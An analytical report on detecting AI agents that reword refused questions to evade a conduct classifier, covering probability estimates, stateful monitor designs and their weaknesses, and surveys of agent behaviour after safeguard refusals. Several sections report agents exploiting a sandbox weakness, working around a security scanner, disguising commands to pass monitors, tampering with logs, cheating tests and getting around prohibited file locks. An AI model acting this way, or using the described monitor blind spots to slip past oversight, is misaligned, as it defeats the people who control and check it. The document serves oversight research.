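Confusion is an ordinary failure for AI agents. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) describes agents that receive a vague request and act on one interpretation without asking what the user meant. Such an agent could send three versions of a question because it had made three different guesses about what its operator wanted.

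The last few rows of the table overlap. The official's message resembles an injected instruction because it is a text from an outsider that tries to redirect the agent. Over-eagerness also overlaps with evasion. In its September assessment, Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks; they did harm in the narrow pursuit of those tasks. An evasive purchasing agent would probably also be trying to complete what it took to be its job, not acting out of loyalty to the official. If it received the refusal, left out the fact that led to it and went ahead, that is still evasion, even if it did so to complete its job.

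An investigator should check for outside interference and broken software before drawing conclusions about the agent's values. *The Shadow Self* (2026) likewise distinguishes misuse, malfunction and misalignment, and tests for misalignment only where the agent works reliably and its inputs are benign.

### The agent's intent and the operator's

If the retailer ordered its agent to find a wording that passes, the relevant intent is the retailer's. Ashton compares this to using a tool, since a person who intends a crime and has a program carry it out is guilty in the usual way. The case is harder if the agent found the wording without such an order. The retailer might be negligent, but it can't be an accessory, because that requires someone else to have committed a crime, and the law doesn't treat an AI system as able to commit one.

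Ashton describes *Quoine v B2C2*, in which a Singapore court dealt with a simpler program. After a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, a trading program completed sales at about 250 times the going rate. The exchange canceled them and argued that the contracts were void because the other side must have known the price was a mistake. The judges reasoned that because the program always gave the same output for the same input, the relevant knowledge was its programmer's when he wrote it. He had set the price nine months earlier as a safeguard for an empty market. The exchange couldn't show that he had expected to profit from a mistake, so its argument failed.

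This reasoning doesn't apply well to the purchasing agent, since nobody at the retailer wrote the 10:09 question. *Operational Agency* (2026) proposes tracing a system's goals back to the state of mind of its developer and deployer. That works where someone built the goal in, as with a system rewarded for getting around copyright protection. But the retailer told its agent to consider price, quality and reputation, which appears innocent. To attribute evasion to the retailer, an investigator would want evidence from outside the log, such as an instruction to keep the official happy, or proof that managers had seen earlier near-variants and left the agent running.

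### The arithmetic

A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is under one explanation than under another. If the ratio is 1, the evidence doesn't help to choose between them. Järviniemi and colleagues give an example from Mythos 5, which often inferred that the project's maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file.

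Suppose that 1 session in 1,000 is evasive, and that near-variants appear in 60 percent of evasive sessions and 1 percent of the others. These numbers are invented, but they are fairly favorable to the log as evidence. The pattern is 60 times as likely in an evasive session as in an innocent one, but the probability that a session with the pattern is evasive is only about 5.7 percent, because innocent sessions are so much more common.

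Now add a second sign: the agent acted on the approved version of its question while the true facts matched a version that the classifier had refused. Suppose this happens in 40 percent of evasive sessions and 2 percent of the others, a ratio of 20. In 100,000 sessions, the counts are as follows:

| Sessions | Evasive | Not evasive | Share that is evasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
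| With near-variants | 60 | 999 | 5.7% |
| With both signs, if they are independent | 24 | 20 | 55% |
| With both signs, if confusion often causes both | 24 | 200 | 11% |

Multiplying odds gives the same results. The starting odds are 1 to 999. Multiplying by 60 gives 60 to 999, and then multiplying by 20 gives 1,200 to 999, or a probability of about 55 percent.

The second multiplication is valid only if the signs are independent within each group, so that an innocent session with near-variants is no more likely than any other innocent session to show the mismatch. This assumption may well be false, because an agent that garbles its descriptions will both ask repeatedly and act on a description that doesn't fit the facts. In the last row of the table, 20 percent of the innocent sessions with near-variants also show the mismatch. The second sign then has a ratio of only 2 among sessions with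 the first, and the probability rises only to 11 percent. If the second sign merely repeated the first, the probability would stay at 5.7 percent.

Dependence between the signs can also raise the probability. If innocent agents that ask twice tend to be careful, perhaps only 0.5 percent of them would show the mismatch, and the probability would rise to about 83 percent. The ratio should always come from sessions that already show the earlier signs, and someone has to measure it by checking a sample of those sessions by hand.

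The base rate matters just as much, and it varies enormously with the setting. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found four incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of AISI's 43 test runs, which had internet access on and safeguards off. Neither figure measures evasive questions, but if evasion were as common as 9 in 43, the same near-variants would raise the probability of evasion to about 94 percent. UK AISI also found that every model in one of its analyses tried to cheat on cybersecurity tests some of the time, at rates that seemed to depend more on how developers had trained the model than on how capable it was. A base rate therefore has to come from the same model doing similar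 work.

Ruling out innocent explanations one by one can help more than finding a better pattern. Suppose software tests account for 60 percent of the innocent sessions with near-variants. If engineers label their test traffic, an analyst can remove it, which leaves about 400 innocent sessions instead of 999. The probability of evasion then more than doubles, to 13 percent.

Diligence is harder to rule out as an explanation. The likelihood ratio of 60 compares evasive sessions with all other sessions, and in most of those others the agent had no reason to ask twice. The purchasing agent may have been learning the rule or looking for a pretext. It would have asked the second question in either case, so that question's likelihood ratio between the two explanations is close to 1.

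### Matching the log against the act

Investigators therefore learn most by comparing the log with what the agent did next. They need the description the classifier refused, the one it approved, and the facts at the time of the act. If the supplier was never late, the approved description was false, and the remaining explanations are evasion, confusion or bad delivery data. If the supplier was late twice, how the agent treated other late suppliers helps show whether the lateness was a pretext or the agent was being diligent.

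Within the log, the change between versions is probably the most useful evidence, since removing only the fact behind the refusal is more suspicious than changing the plan. The time of the relevant lookup also helps, if the retailer's systems recorded it. An agent that opened the delivery records at 9:50 was already considering lateness before it asked anything, whereas one that first opened them at 10:05 may have been looking for a reason. But a diligent agent might also check the records late, so the timing is only modest evidence.

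The number of repeated queries is weaker evidence, because tests and network faults can produce many. The agent's own explanations are also poor evidence. Anthropic removes the agent's prose and the results of its tool calls from the input to the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, so that the classifier will "judge what the agent did, not what the agent said". Putting both back made the classifier worse at catching over-eager actions. Reasoning traces can also mislead. Anthropic found that its new monitors that read models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's argument that everything was simulated persuaded them too.

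### How much proof is enough

How much proof is needed depends on the action it would justify. If acting against an innocent agent costs *A*, and failing to act against an evasive one costs *B*, then acting is worthwhile when the probability of evasion exceeds *A*/(*A* + *B*). Suppose a missed evasion costs $1,000. A review that costs $20 in staff time is worthwhile above about 2 percent, a pause that costs $500 in delayed orders above 33 percent, and a sanction that costs the retailer $50,000 in lost business above 98 percent.

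With these figures, near-variants alone justify a review but not a pause. Reviewers would look at about 18 sessions for each evasive one, which is tedious but manageable. Near-variants combined with a mismatch with the facts justify a pause if the two signs are independent, though 20 of the 44 paused agents would be innocent. If confusion often causes both signs, the 11 percent isn't enough to justify a pause.

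Deployed systems sometimes pause an agent without estimating its intent. Auto mode, for example, stops the agent and calls in a person after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. Auto mode is a gate, so each refusal blocks an attempted action rather than just answering a question, but the rule is sensible mainly because a mistaken stop does little harm.

A sanction should require stronger evidence. A probability of 55 percent would just meet the civil "more likely than not" standard that applied in the Krafton case, but a trade association that expelled members on that basis would be wrong almost half the time. To get from 55 to 98 percent, it would need further, independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 42. A controlled rerun might provide that, if the retailer allowed one and the agent didn't recognize it as a test. Under the Massachusetts rule on consciousness of guilt,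 jurors may never convict on such evidence alone, and the same limit seems right for near-variants.

The association could avoid much of this by holding its members responsible for the accuracy of what their agents tell the classifier. A false description would then be a breach whatever the agent intended, which is a form of strict liability. But this rule would not cover a true description used as a pretext.

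## How can a monitor pick out repeated near-identical questions?

A stateful monitor, which evaluates each query together with earlier ones, can look for questions that are close in meaning. A search for identical text would miss the purchasing agent's second question because the agent changed the text, and a busy classifier might answer thousands of other queries between the first question at 10:02 and the second at 10:09.

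Engineers built existing stateful monitors to stop people from misusing AI systems. Nobody appears to have tested one on questions about what conduct is permitted, so the detection rates below come from image classifiers, chatbots and coding agents.

### One query or a whole history

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the difference between stateless and stateful classifiers. A stateless classifier computes its decision from the current query alone, as O(*q*ₜ), where *q*ₜ is the query at time *t*. A stateful one computes F(*q*ₜ, *H*ₜ₋₁), where *H*ₜ₋₁ is the history of all earlier queries.

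A full query history keeps growing, so in practice a monitor stores a summary of it, called the state *S*. The monitor makes each decision from the new query *q*ₜ and the previous state *S*ₜ₋₁, then updates the state with a rule U: *S*ₜ = U(*S*ₜ₋₁, *q*ₜ).

The trade association could keep its conduct classifier stateless and run a stateful monitor beside it. The classifier would then give the question about late deliveries the same answer whatever the agent had asked earlier, which seems right for a rule that applies to everyone. Only the monitor would take the 10:02 question into account.

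### From a question to a group

The first step is to turn each question into a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. An embedding model does this in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of how close two vectors *a* and *b* are is their cosine similarity:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

Cosine similarity multiplies the matching numbers in two vectors, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means the texts have little to do with each other. *A Three-Layer Caching Architecture for Low-Latency LLM Web Search* (2026) describes a system that saves computation by reusing stored answers. In that system, "weather India" and "India weather forecast" score about 0.94, and any pair scoring 0.90 or higher is treated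 as the same question.

Real vectors have no labeled parts, but suppose for illustration that an embedding had only three numbers, one for each topic:

| Question | Stop buying | Criticism of an official | Late deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing agent, 10:02 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Purchasing agent, 10:09 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Another retailer's agent, about a different late supplier | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 |

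Each vector has length 1, so the similarity between the purchasing agent's two questions is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The similarity between its second question and the other retailer's is 1. A real embedding would reflect the suppliers' names and make the second score somewhat lower, but the agent's second question would probably still be closer to the other retailer's than to its own first question. Leaving out the damaging fact makes the agent's question less like the one the classifier refused and more like innocent questions from others.

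The next step is to group similar questions. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor for coding agents that does this in real time. Its targets are people who split a cyberattack into harmless-looking tasks across many accounts. For each request, it works as follows:

1. A first model reads the request on its own and gives it a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
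2. An embedding model turns the request into a vector.
3. The monitor compares the vector with the center of each group of earlier requests. If the closest center is similar enough, the request joins that group and the center shifts slightly. If not, the request starts a new group.
4. The monitor stores the request and its score with the group, leaving out exact duplicates.
5. If the request scores high, or if its group has accumulated enough moderately suspicious requests from other sessions, a second model reads it alongside the most suspicious ones in the group and decides whether to allow it. All other requests go through.

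This takes much less computation than comparing each request with every earlier one. If a million stored requests form 5,000 groups, the monitor makes 5,000 comparisons instead of a million. Regrouping everything at intervals, as Anthropic's Clio system does to study how people use the company's models, would be too slow for live traffic. The second model runs so rarely that it adds almost no delay to about 99 percent of requests. Ignoring exact duplicates in a query log would also keep repeats caused by network faults from looking like persistence.

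This monitor would probably miss the purchasing agent. The agent's 10:02 question might start a group about political pressure. Its 10:09 question would join the closest group, which would be full of other retailers' questions about late suppliers, and would not look suspicious there. Brown and colleagues ran into a similar problem when testers attacked their monitor for two months, because differences in vocabulary could put related requests in different neighboring groups. The final version therefore checks each request against several related groups. With that change, the monitor might consider the 10:02 question alongside the 10:09 one, but two questions, one of them entirely ordinary, are unlikely to be enough evidence to trigger the second model.

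### Stateful detection in image classifiers

The idea of watching for similar queries comes from image recognition. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Chen, Carlini and Wagner wanted to catch people making adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that a person hardly notices but a classifier mislabels them. An attacker who sees only the classifier's answers has to find such an alteration by trial and error, submitting thousands of nearly identical images.

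One detector stores each account's recent queries as vectors and calculates the average distance from a new query to the 50 nearest earlier ones. It flags the query if that average is below a threshold, set so that only 0.1 percent of ordinary images would trigger it. Two standard attacks needed about 14,700 and 325,000 queries on average to succeed, and they triggered 288 and 6,377 detections along the way. Each attack was therefore detected about once every 51 queries, which is close to the maximum rate for a detector that needs 50 earlier queries.

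Even with images, similarity alone can mislead a monitor, because a security camera also produces a long run of nearly identical pictures. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) tested Blacklight, an earlier similarity detector, on streams that included camera stills. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Blacklight caught 91 percent of attack queries on average, but its false-positive rate was 42 percent. When they tuned it to remove the false positives, it caught only 54 percent of attack queries.

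Some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derived upper limits on how much a broad class of these detectors can catch.

Lee and colleagues improved the trade-off with a detector that first collects similar queries and then tests whether the classifier's confidence scores are correlated over time. An attacker chooses each image based on the previous answers, so the classifier's confidence in its label tends to drift over the sequence, whereas with camera stills it only fluctuates. On ImageNet, the added test reduced the false-positive rate to 6 percent, and the detector still caught almost every attack query. The test needs a sequence of at least 15 similar queries, so it couldn't be applied to the purchasing agent, which sent two.

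### Why text is harder

Text is harder to monitor than images, partly because it is easy to reword. Two questions can have the same meaning and hardly a word in common, so the monitor depends on how well the embedding model captures meaning. Questions that look alike can also differ in a detail that changes the answer. If a contract lets a retailer drop a supplier after two late deliveries, a question about a supplier that was late once and a question about one that was late twice are nearly identical as text but have opposite answers. *TweakLLM* (2025) reports that when a system matched pairs of questions at a similarity of 0.70 or more, about 10 percent of the matches would have returned an answer that didn't address the question. *KGCache* (2026) treats embedding similarity as a way to find candidate matches, not as proof that two questions have the same intent.

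The other difficulty is that ordinary users often send similar queries. The best evidence comes from engineers who design caches to save money on repeated questions. *Multi-Turn Semantic Caching for Low-Cost LLM Serving* (2026) cites an estimate that about 31 percent of ChatGPT users' queries resemble earlier ones. *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (2026) examined a stream of web searches in which 70 percent of queries had at least one paraphrase elsewhere in the stream.

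*Local-Splitter* (2026), a study of ways to reduce the cost of coding agents, reports that agents also often ask variants of the same question within a single session, such as what a file does and then how it works. The paper doesn't give a rate, and these questions are about code rather than conduct. Still, the earlier calculation may be optimistic in assuming that near-variants appear in 1 percent of innocent sessions. If they appeared in 10 percent, the probability that a session with near-variants is evasive would fall from 5.7 percent to about 0.6 percent.

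### Monitors for language models

A monitor for text therefore has to judge similar questions as a group, which is why these designs add a second model. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version, which keeps up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts, however old they are, and has a second model read them together. Its score is how often it ranks a harmful case above a harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Llama-3-70B, a general-purpose model, scored 0.71 on single prompts and 0.86 when it read the stored set. A smaller model trained for safety screening improved only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the benefit of keeping a history depends heavily on the model that reads it. False positives also rose considerably when harmful prompts made up a small share of a user's history.

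Brown and colleagues (2026) tested their stateful monitor on attack conversations mixed with 10 or 100 times as many ordinary ones. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any part of it. At 10 to 1, the stateful monitor caught 81 to 87 percent of attacks and wrongly refused something in 2.4 to 3.1 percent of ordinary conversations. A stateless monitor caught 75 percent with a false-positive rate of 2.7 percent. At 100 to 1, the stateful monitor caught 66 percent and the stateless one 55 percent, both with a false-positive rate of about 1.5 percent. Keeping state clearly helped, but a real query log might contain far more than 100 innocent sessions for each evasive one.

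Both of these monitors look for a forbidden task that someone has split into pieces. Unlike near-variants, the pieces may not resemble each other at all. Sun and colleagues train an embedding model to place requests with the same harmful purpose close together, even when they share few words. This could flag innocent people who ask about the same topic, so they use a second embedding model, not trained for this task, as a check. Together, the two models caught more than 76 percent of harmful purposes with a false-positive rate below 0.2 percent.

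A similar approach might help with consultations. The association could train an embedding model to place two questions together when they concern the same act, whatever reason they give, so that the purchasing agent's two questions would end up side by side. Training would require many pairs of questions that people had already matched by act.

The closest match to repeated near-identical questions is probably progressive probing, in which someone keeps rephrasing a request in the hope of a better result. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvGuard, a monitor meant to detect people who probe a chatbot to extract its system prompt, the hidden instructions from its developer. AdvGuard first checks each question on its own, then links it to the most similar earlier question in the session if the similarity exceeds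 a threshold. Over time the links form chains and clusters.

The simplest way to use these links is to add up the similarities in each cluster and flag any total above a fixed limit. This works badly, because ordinary conversation also consists of related questions. Nayan and colleagues tried several rules on three collections of chats, and the table shows how often each gave a false positive:

| Rule | OASST1 | WildChat | ChatAlpaca |
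|---|---|---|---|
| Total similarity of at least 0.5 | 29.5% | 49.6% | 68.6% |
| The same, with at least 10 questions | 5.6% | 9.5% | 17.7% |
| Total is a statistical outlier | 0% | 6.7% | 3.5% |
| Outlier, then a check of the pattern of links | 0% | 3.2% | 0% |

The first rule would flag the purchasing agent, since one link of 0.64 already exceeds 0.5, but it would also flag almost anyone who asked a follow-up question. The outlier rule does better because it flags a cluster only if its total is extreme compared with the others. The last rule adds a small neural network that takes the arrangement of the links into account. Four equal links have the same total whether they form a chain, in which each question follows from the one before, or a star, in which every question links back to the same starting question. Neither shape proves probing by itself, but the network can learn which arrangements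 are typical of it.

With all its stages, AdvGuard caught 91 to 100 percent of hostile queries mixed into ordinary questions, with a false-positive rate of at most 3.4 percent. These are strong results, but one query in ten in the test was hostile, far more than an association should expect from its members. The monitor was also less precise outside its specialty, with a false-positive rate of 10.1 percent on jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to ignore its safety rules.

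AdvGuard also needs a fairly long history. In one representative test, it caught 45 percent of hostile queries with clusters of 5 queries, 62 percent with 10, 97 percent with 20 and 98 percent with 30. Nayan and colleagues chose 30.

Grouping similar questions can also disrupt automated attacks that search for wording a safety classifier will let through. In *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) found that grouping cut one standard attack's success rate from 77 to 0 percent and another's from 80 to 9 percent, but that attackers who adapt can still succeed.

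### Looking for a permitted act

These monitors try to catch people who want a harmful output, such as a working cyberattack or a company's hidden instructions. The damage comes from the output, so refusing to produce it prevents the damage. The second model also has the fairly clear task of judging whether the requests would be refused if someone had made them all at once.

A "permitted" from a conduct classifier, by contrast, harms nobody by itself. Reading the questions together also doesn't show whether an agent is evading the rule, since an agent that is learning the rule can ask the same two questions. Looking for a trend, as Lee and colleagues do, wouldn't separate the two agents, because the classifier's answers to both move from "not permitted" toward "permitted".

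When a group of questions looks suspicious, the classifier should still answer as usual and mark the questions for comparison with the retailer's purchase orders. Refusing to answer would cut off an agent that was still learning the rule, and it wouldn't stop an evasive agent from acting, because the classifier's answers are only advisory.

Unlike the other monitors, the association knows which questions its classifier refused, so it can concentrate on what the same agent asks after a refusal. If the log stores the operator, the supplier and the planned act in separate fields, the monitor can match them exactly instead of relying on a similarity of 0.64. A simple rule could then flag any question that has the same operator, supplier, act and rule version as an earlier question but a different answer. This rule would find the 10:09 question and would need only two questions to work, while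 AdvGuard needs 30.

A second model could then list what changed between the questions, which in this case is the reason but not the act. Embeddings would still help catch repeats that exact matching misses, such as when an agent first asks whether it may drop a supplier and later asks whether it may let the supplier's contract lapse.

Such a monitor would probably be easier to build than to evaluate. Researchers who study misuse know which requests in their tests are hostile because they planted those requests. To label real consultations, someone would have to use purchasing records or controlled reruns to find out why each agent asked again. Without those labels, testers could measure how many near-variants a monitor finds, but not how many of them are evasive.

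## What do deployed AI agents do after a classifier refuses them?

No public log shows what agents do after a conduct classifier refuses them. But developers of coding agents in daily use have reported some of what happens after a permission classifier refuses an action. These classifiers block the actions they refuse, so the agent has to drop the action, change its plan, ask a person or get around the block.

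### Claude Code's auto mode

By default, Claude Code used to ask its user to approve commands before running them. In auto mode, a classifier decides whether to approve them instead. Auto mode began as a research preview in March 2026 and became generally available in July (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). On August 14 it became the default for new sessions on several plans (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

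Low-risk actions, such as reading files or editing code inside the project, skip the classifier. The classifier reviews most other actions in two stages. First, a quick filter, tuned to block when in doubt, allows or blocks the action. If the filter blocks it, the classifier reviews the action again, this time reasoning before it decides.

Anthropic tested the two-stage system on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. The quick filter alone would have blocked 8.5 percent of the harmless ones, but the two stages together blocked only 0.4 percent. On 52 real over-eager actions, the full system missed 17 percent. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to.

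When the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to bypass the block. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

The user may not be much of a safeguard. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions in which one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent rejected it, whereas auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Among testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts, only about 5 percent rejected it. A user whom auto mode interrupts after three refusals has presumably seen fewer prompts and may look more carefully, but the study didn't test that.

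Unattended runs have no user to ask, so Claude Code originally ended such a run when it reached either refusal limit. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the agent now keeps working, although the blocked action still doesn't run. The record of an unattended run could therefore contain a dozen refusals in a row that no one saw, and an investigator would need to know which version of the software produced it.

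### How often ordinary sessions contain a refusal

Refusals are common in ordinary work. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that a team at Gusto, a technology company that serves small businesses, found a refusal in roughly 10 percent of its own session transcripts since mid-May. This is one team's count, published on Anthropic's product blog, and it doesn't show how many of the refusals were mistakes.

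Still, it limits how strongly a refusal can indicate evasion. If 10 percent of ordinary sessions contain a refusal, a refusal can be at most ten times as likely in an evasive session as in an ordinary one, even if every evasive session contains one. At the base rate used earlier, 1 evasive session in 1,000, a refusal would raise the probability of evasion to at most about 1 percent.

The classifier's mistakes could account for a rate like Gusto's. If it wrongly blocks 0.4 percent of harmless actions, and its mistakes are independent, a session with 26 reviewed actions has about a 10 percent chance of at least one wrongful refusal. With 100 actions, the chance is about 33 percent. An agent that works overnight will probably be refused a few times whatever its intentions.

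Three refusals in a row may all come from the same mistake. A classifier that doesn't know a server belongs to the user's company, for example, will probably block every attempt to use it. If mistakes were independent, the chance that the classifier would wrongly block three particular actions in a row would be 0.004 cubed, or about 1 in 16 million. Anthropic tells users that repeated blocks "usually mean the classifier is missing context" about their systems. Users can approve a blocked action from a list, and administrators can add trusted systems to the settings.

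*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) reports similar clustering among 12 coding agents given 89 ordinary tasks under security restrictions typical of large companies. The operating system, rather than a classifier, enforced the restrictions, and nobody told the agents about them. Under the strictest policy, about a third of runs hit at least one block. Runs that hit the network restriction averaged 10.5 denials, while those that hit a limit on the agent's privileges averaged 1.4.

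How often agents were blocked depended heavily on the task. On tasks where the standard solution still worked under the strictest policy, 14 percent of runs hit a block, compared with 68 percent on tasks that the policy made impossible. Five tasks produced half of the denials. A raw count of refusals therefore reflects the assignment and the environment at least as much as the agent. A fairer measure would compare an agent with others doing the same task. The purchasing agent, for example, would be compared with other retailers' agents that were also considering whether to drop a supplier.

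A monitor for query logs would probably do better with a recent rate of denials than a running total, because a long session can reach a fixed total through classifier mistakes alone. At a 0.4 percent error rate, a session with 5,000 reviewed actions would reach auto mode's limit of 20 this way. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar limit of three denials in a row, but its other limit is 10 denials within the last 50 reviews, which a session doesn't reach just by being long.

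### What agents do next

The most direct figures on what agents do after a refusal come from Codex, which normally works in a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and must request permission to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a separate agent that approves or denies these requests. In a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to review. The reviewer denied seven. Codex continued in a safer way after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

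Seven cases are far too few to give a reliable rate, and Trębacz and colleagues call the snapshot illustrative. They say that Codex finds an acceptable solution after more than half of denials in OpenAI's internal use. They also monitor for attempts to game the reviewer but don't report how often these occur.

Anthropic describes three internal cases. In one, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do. In another, Claude attempted a mass shutdown of computing jobs. In the third, it tried to get administrator rights when the user wanted read-only access to billing. Anthropic says that in every case Claude found a safer path or checked with the user. It chose these cases to show auto mode working, so they don't establish how often refusals end this well.

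Designers sometimes want a refused agent to try nearly the same thing again. Auto mode blocks certain deletion commands when the classifier can't tell which folder they would delete. If the agent repeats the command with the full location written out, that block no longer applies. In a log, the two attempts would look like near-variants of the same act, the first refused and the second approved. Unlike the purchasing agent, which left out the fact that had led to its refusal, this agent added the fact the classifier needed.

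A workaround can also be legitimate. Davidovich and colleagues looked closely at one agent on two tasks. They found that most of its extra cost under the strict policy came from using only permitted means to build substitutes for what it couldn't reach, for example by assembling a tool from its source code.

Controlled tests also show a less reassuring kind of persistence, in which agents keep working after they have seen enough to know they can't fix the problem. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models software repairs to make and introduced faults into the environment. Some faults, such as a folder the agent had no permission to change, could be fixed only by someone else. For each run, the researchers marked the point at which the agent had seen enough to know this, which came after seven or eight steps on average. The agents then made another 38.9 tool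 calls on average, and about a third of the runs continued until they hit a limit.

In 3.9 percent of these runs, the agent tried something unsafe after that point, such as guessing a password or disabling a test it was supposed to pass. Chen and colleagues detected no unsafe requests before then. Gemini 3.5 Flash made an unsafe request in 18 percent of its runs, while several other models did so in few or none of theirs. When the researchers added a tool for handing the problem to a person, with instructions on when to use it, the overall share fell to 0.7 percent. The tool also led agents to give up too soon in ten runs, handing over faults that would have cleared if they had kept trying.

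However, an agent that can't write to a file may reasonably conclude that something is broken rather than that the edit is forbidden. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, tested these cases separately. They took 100 real coding sessions and, from a chosen point in each, had another model simulate the user and the computer. The agent under test then found that a file it needed to edit was locked. With no rule about locked files, each of three models got around the lock in 87 to 94 of the 100 sessions. When the project's instructions prohibited this, two of the models never did it, and the third, Kimi K3, did it in 13 sessions.

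Those 13 sessions are stronger evidence of intent than the roughly 270 without a rule, because the agent could see the prohibition. In one, Kimi K3 called the rule a hard constraint and then reasoned that it had to work around the rule. In another, it first tried to unlock the file, then reread the rule and left the file alone, so even in this group the agent sometimes reconsidered. A conduct classifier's "not permitted" is closer to the written rule than to the lock. If purchasing agents respond to it as these models responded to the rule, most would comply, and continued attempts would be stronger evidence of intent than attempts to get past an unexplained obstacle.

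### OpenAI's monitoring reports

OpenAI has looked for such attempts in its own staff's use of coding agents. It reported in *How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment* (March 2026) that a model was checking 99.9 percent of this traffic. The monitor read the full conversation, including the agent's reasoning, and OpenAI sent the more serious cases to human reviewers within 30 minutes. OpenAI found agents that had disguised commands to get past monitors, used other copies of themselves to avoid restrictions, and tried to upload files to the public internet. It had not detected any real cases of sabotage or of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims.

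OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model that the company built to work unattended for very long periods. When this model hit a restriction, it often kept trying, whereas earlier models would stop and return to the user.

In one case, the model was working on a public benchmark for training a small language model quickly. Its user had told it to post the results only on Slack, but the benchmark's instructions said to submit them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then used it to submit the results on GitHub. The conflicting instructions may explain why it tried to submit them there, but not why it bypassed the sandbox's restrictions to do so.

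In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was meant to solve. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model worked around the scanner. It told the user it was doing this and wrote the same in its reasoning. An agent's own explanation is often weak evidence, but here it matched the actions and didn't excuse them. Few query logs would contain such clear evidence of purpose.

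OpenAI paused access to the model. It then added a monitor that examines the full sequence of actions in a session, because each step could look acceptable while the sequence led to something nobody would have approved. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether it should continue. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. It gave no rates, so outsiders can't tell how common the problem was before or after the changes.

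OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training them to remember better helped. So when a query log shows an agent repeating a refused question many hours later, the agent may have forgotten the first answer. Forgetting is probably a less likely explanation for the purchasing agent, which asked again after seven minutes. An agent can do a lot in that time, but the second question left out the fact that had led to the refusal.

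### Over-eagerness and independent goals

Both companies mostly attribute this behavior to over-eagerness about the task. In its account of auto mode, Anthropic lists agents with goals of their own as a threat but says it doesn't currently see them in practice. OpenAI reported in March that its models could be too eager to work around restrictions to achieve the user's goal, especially when the request inadvertently encouraged this, and that the company had seen no evidence of motives beyond the task. In July it likewise described unwanted actions that its models took while pursuing what the user had asked for.

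*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) tested Claude Code on harmless tasks, with and without a statement of what the user had authorized. The share of runs with over-eager actions was 0 percent with the statement and 17.1 percent without it. The handover tool in Chen and colleagues' study also had a large effect. Both results offer some support for the explanation that the agent is trying to finish its job and judges its limits poorly. An agent with a hidden aim would have less reason to change its behavior because someone clarified the task or offered help, although it might avoid attention by behaving well whenever the limits were explicit.

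The companies' failure to find independent goals is weaker evidence than it may appear, because they are reporting on their own products and their tools can miss a careful agent. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their reviewer does not protect against scheming, since a model that hides its intent could write a request that looks harmless or act inside the sandbox, which the reviewer does not check.

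Over-eagerness can also do serious damage. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents coordinated for days in July 2026 to cheat on a test and tried to tamper with logs.

If over-eagerness is the main cause, the trade association could prevent some evasion with a small change. Along with each "not permitted", its classifier could return the rule it applied and the name of a person the agent can refer the matter to. Fewer agents would then repeat a question because they misunderstood the answer or saw no other way to finish the job, so reworded questions in the log would be stronger evidence of intent to evade the rule.

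### Refusals from an adviser

It is hard to predict how agents would treat an advisory classifier from how they behave at a gate. A gate's refusal blocks the action, so an agent that is still trying to act has a strong reason to try again, whereas it could go ahead despite an advisory classifier's refusal. Rewording might therefore be rarer in an advisory log than in a gate's log, and acting against the answer more common.

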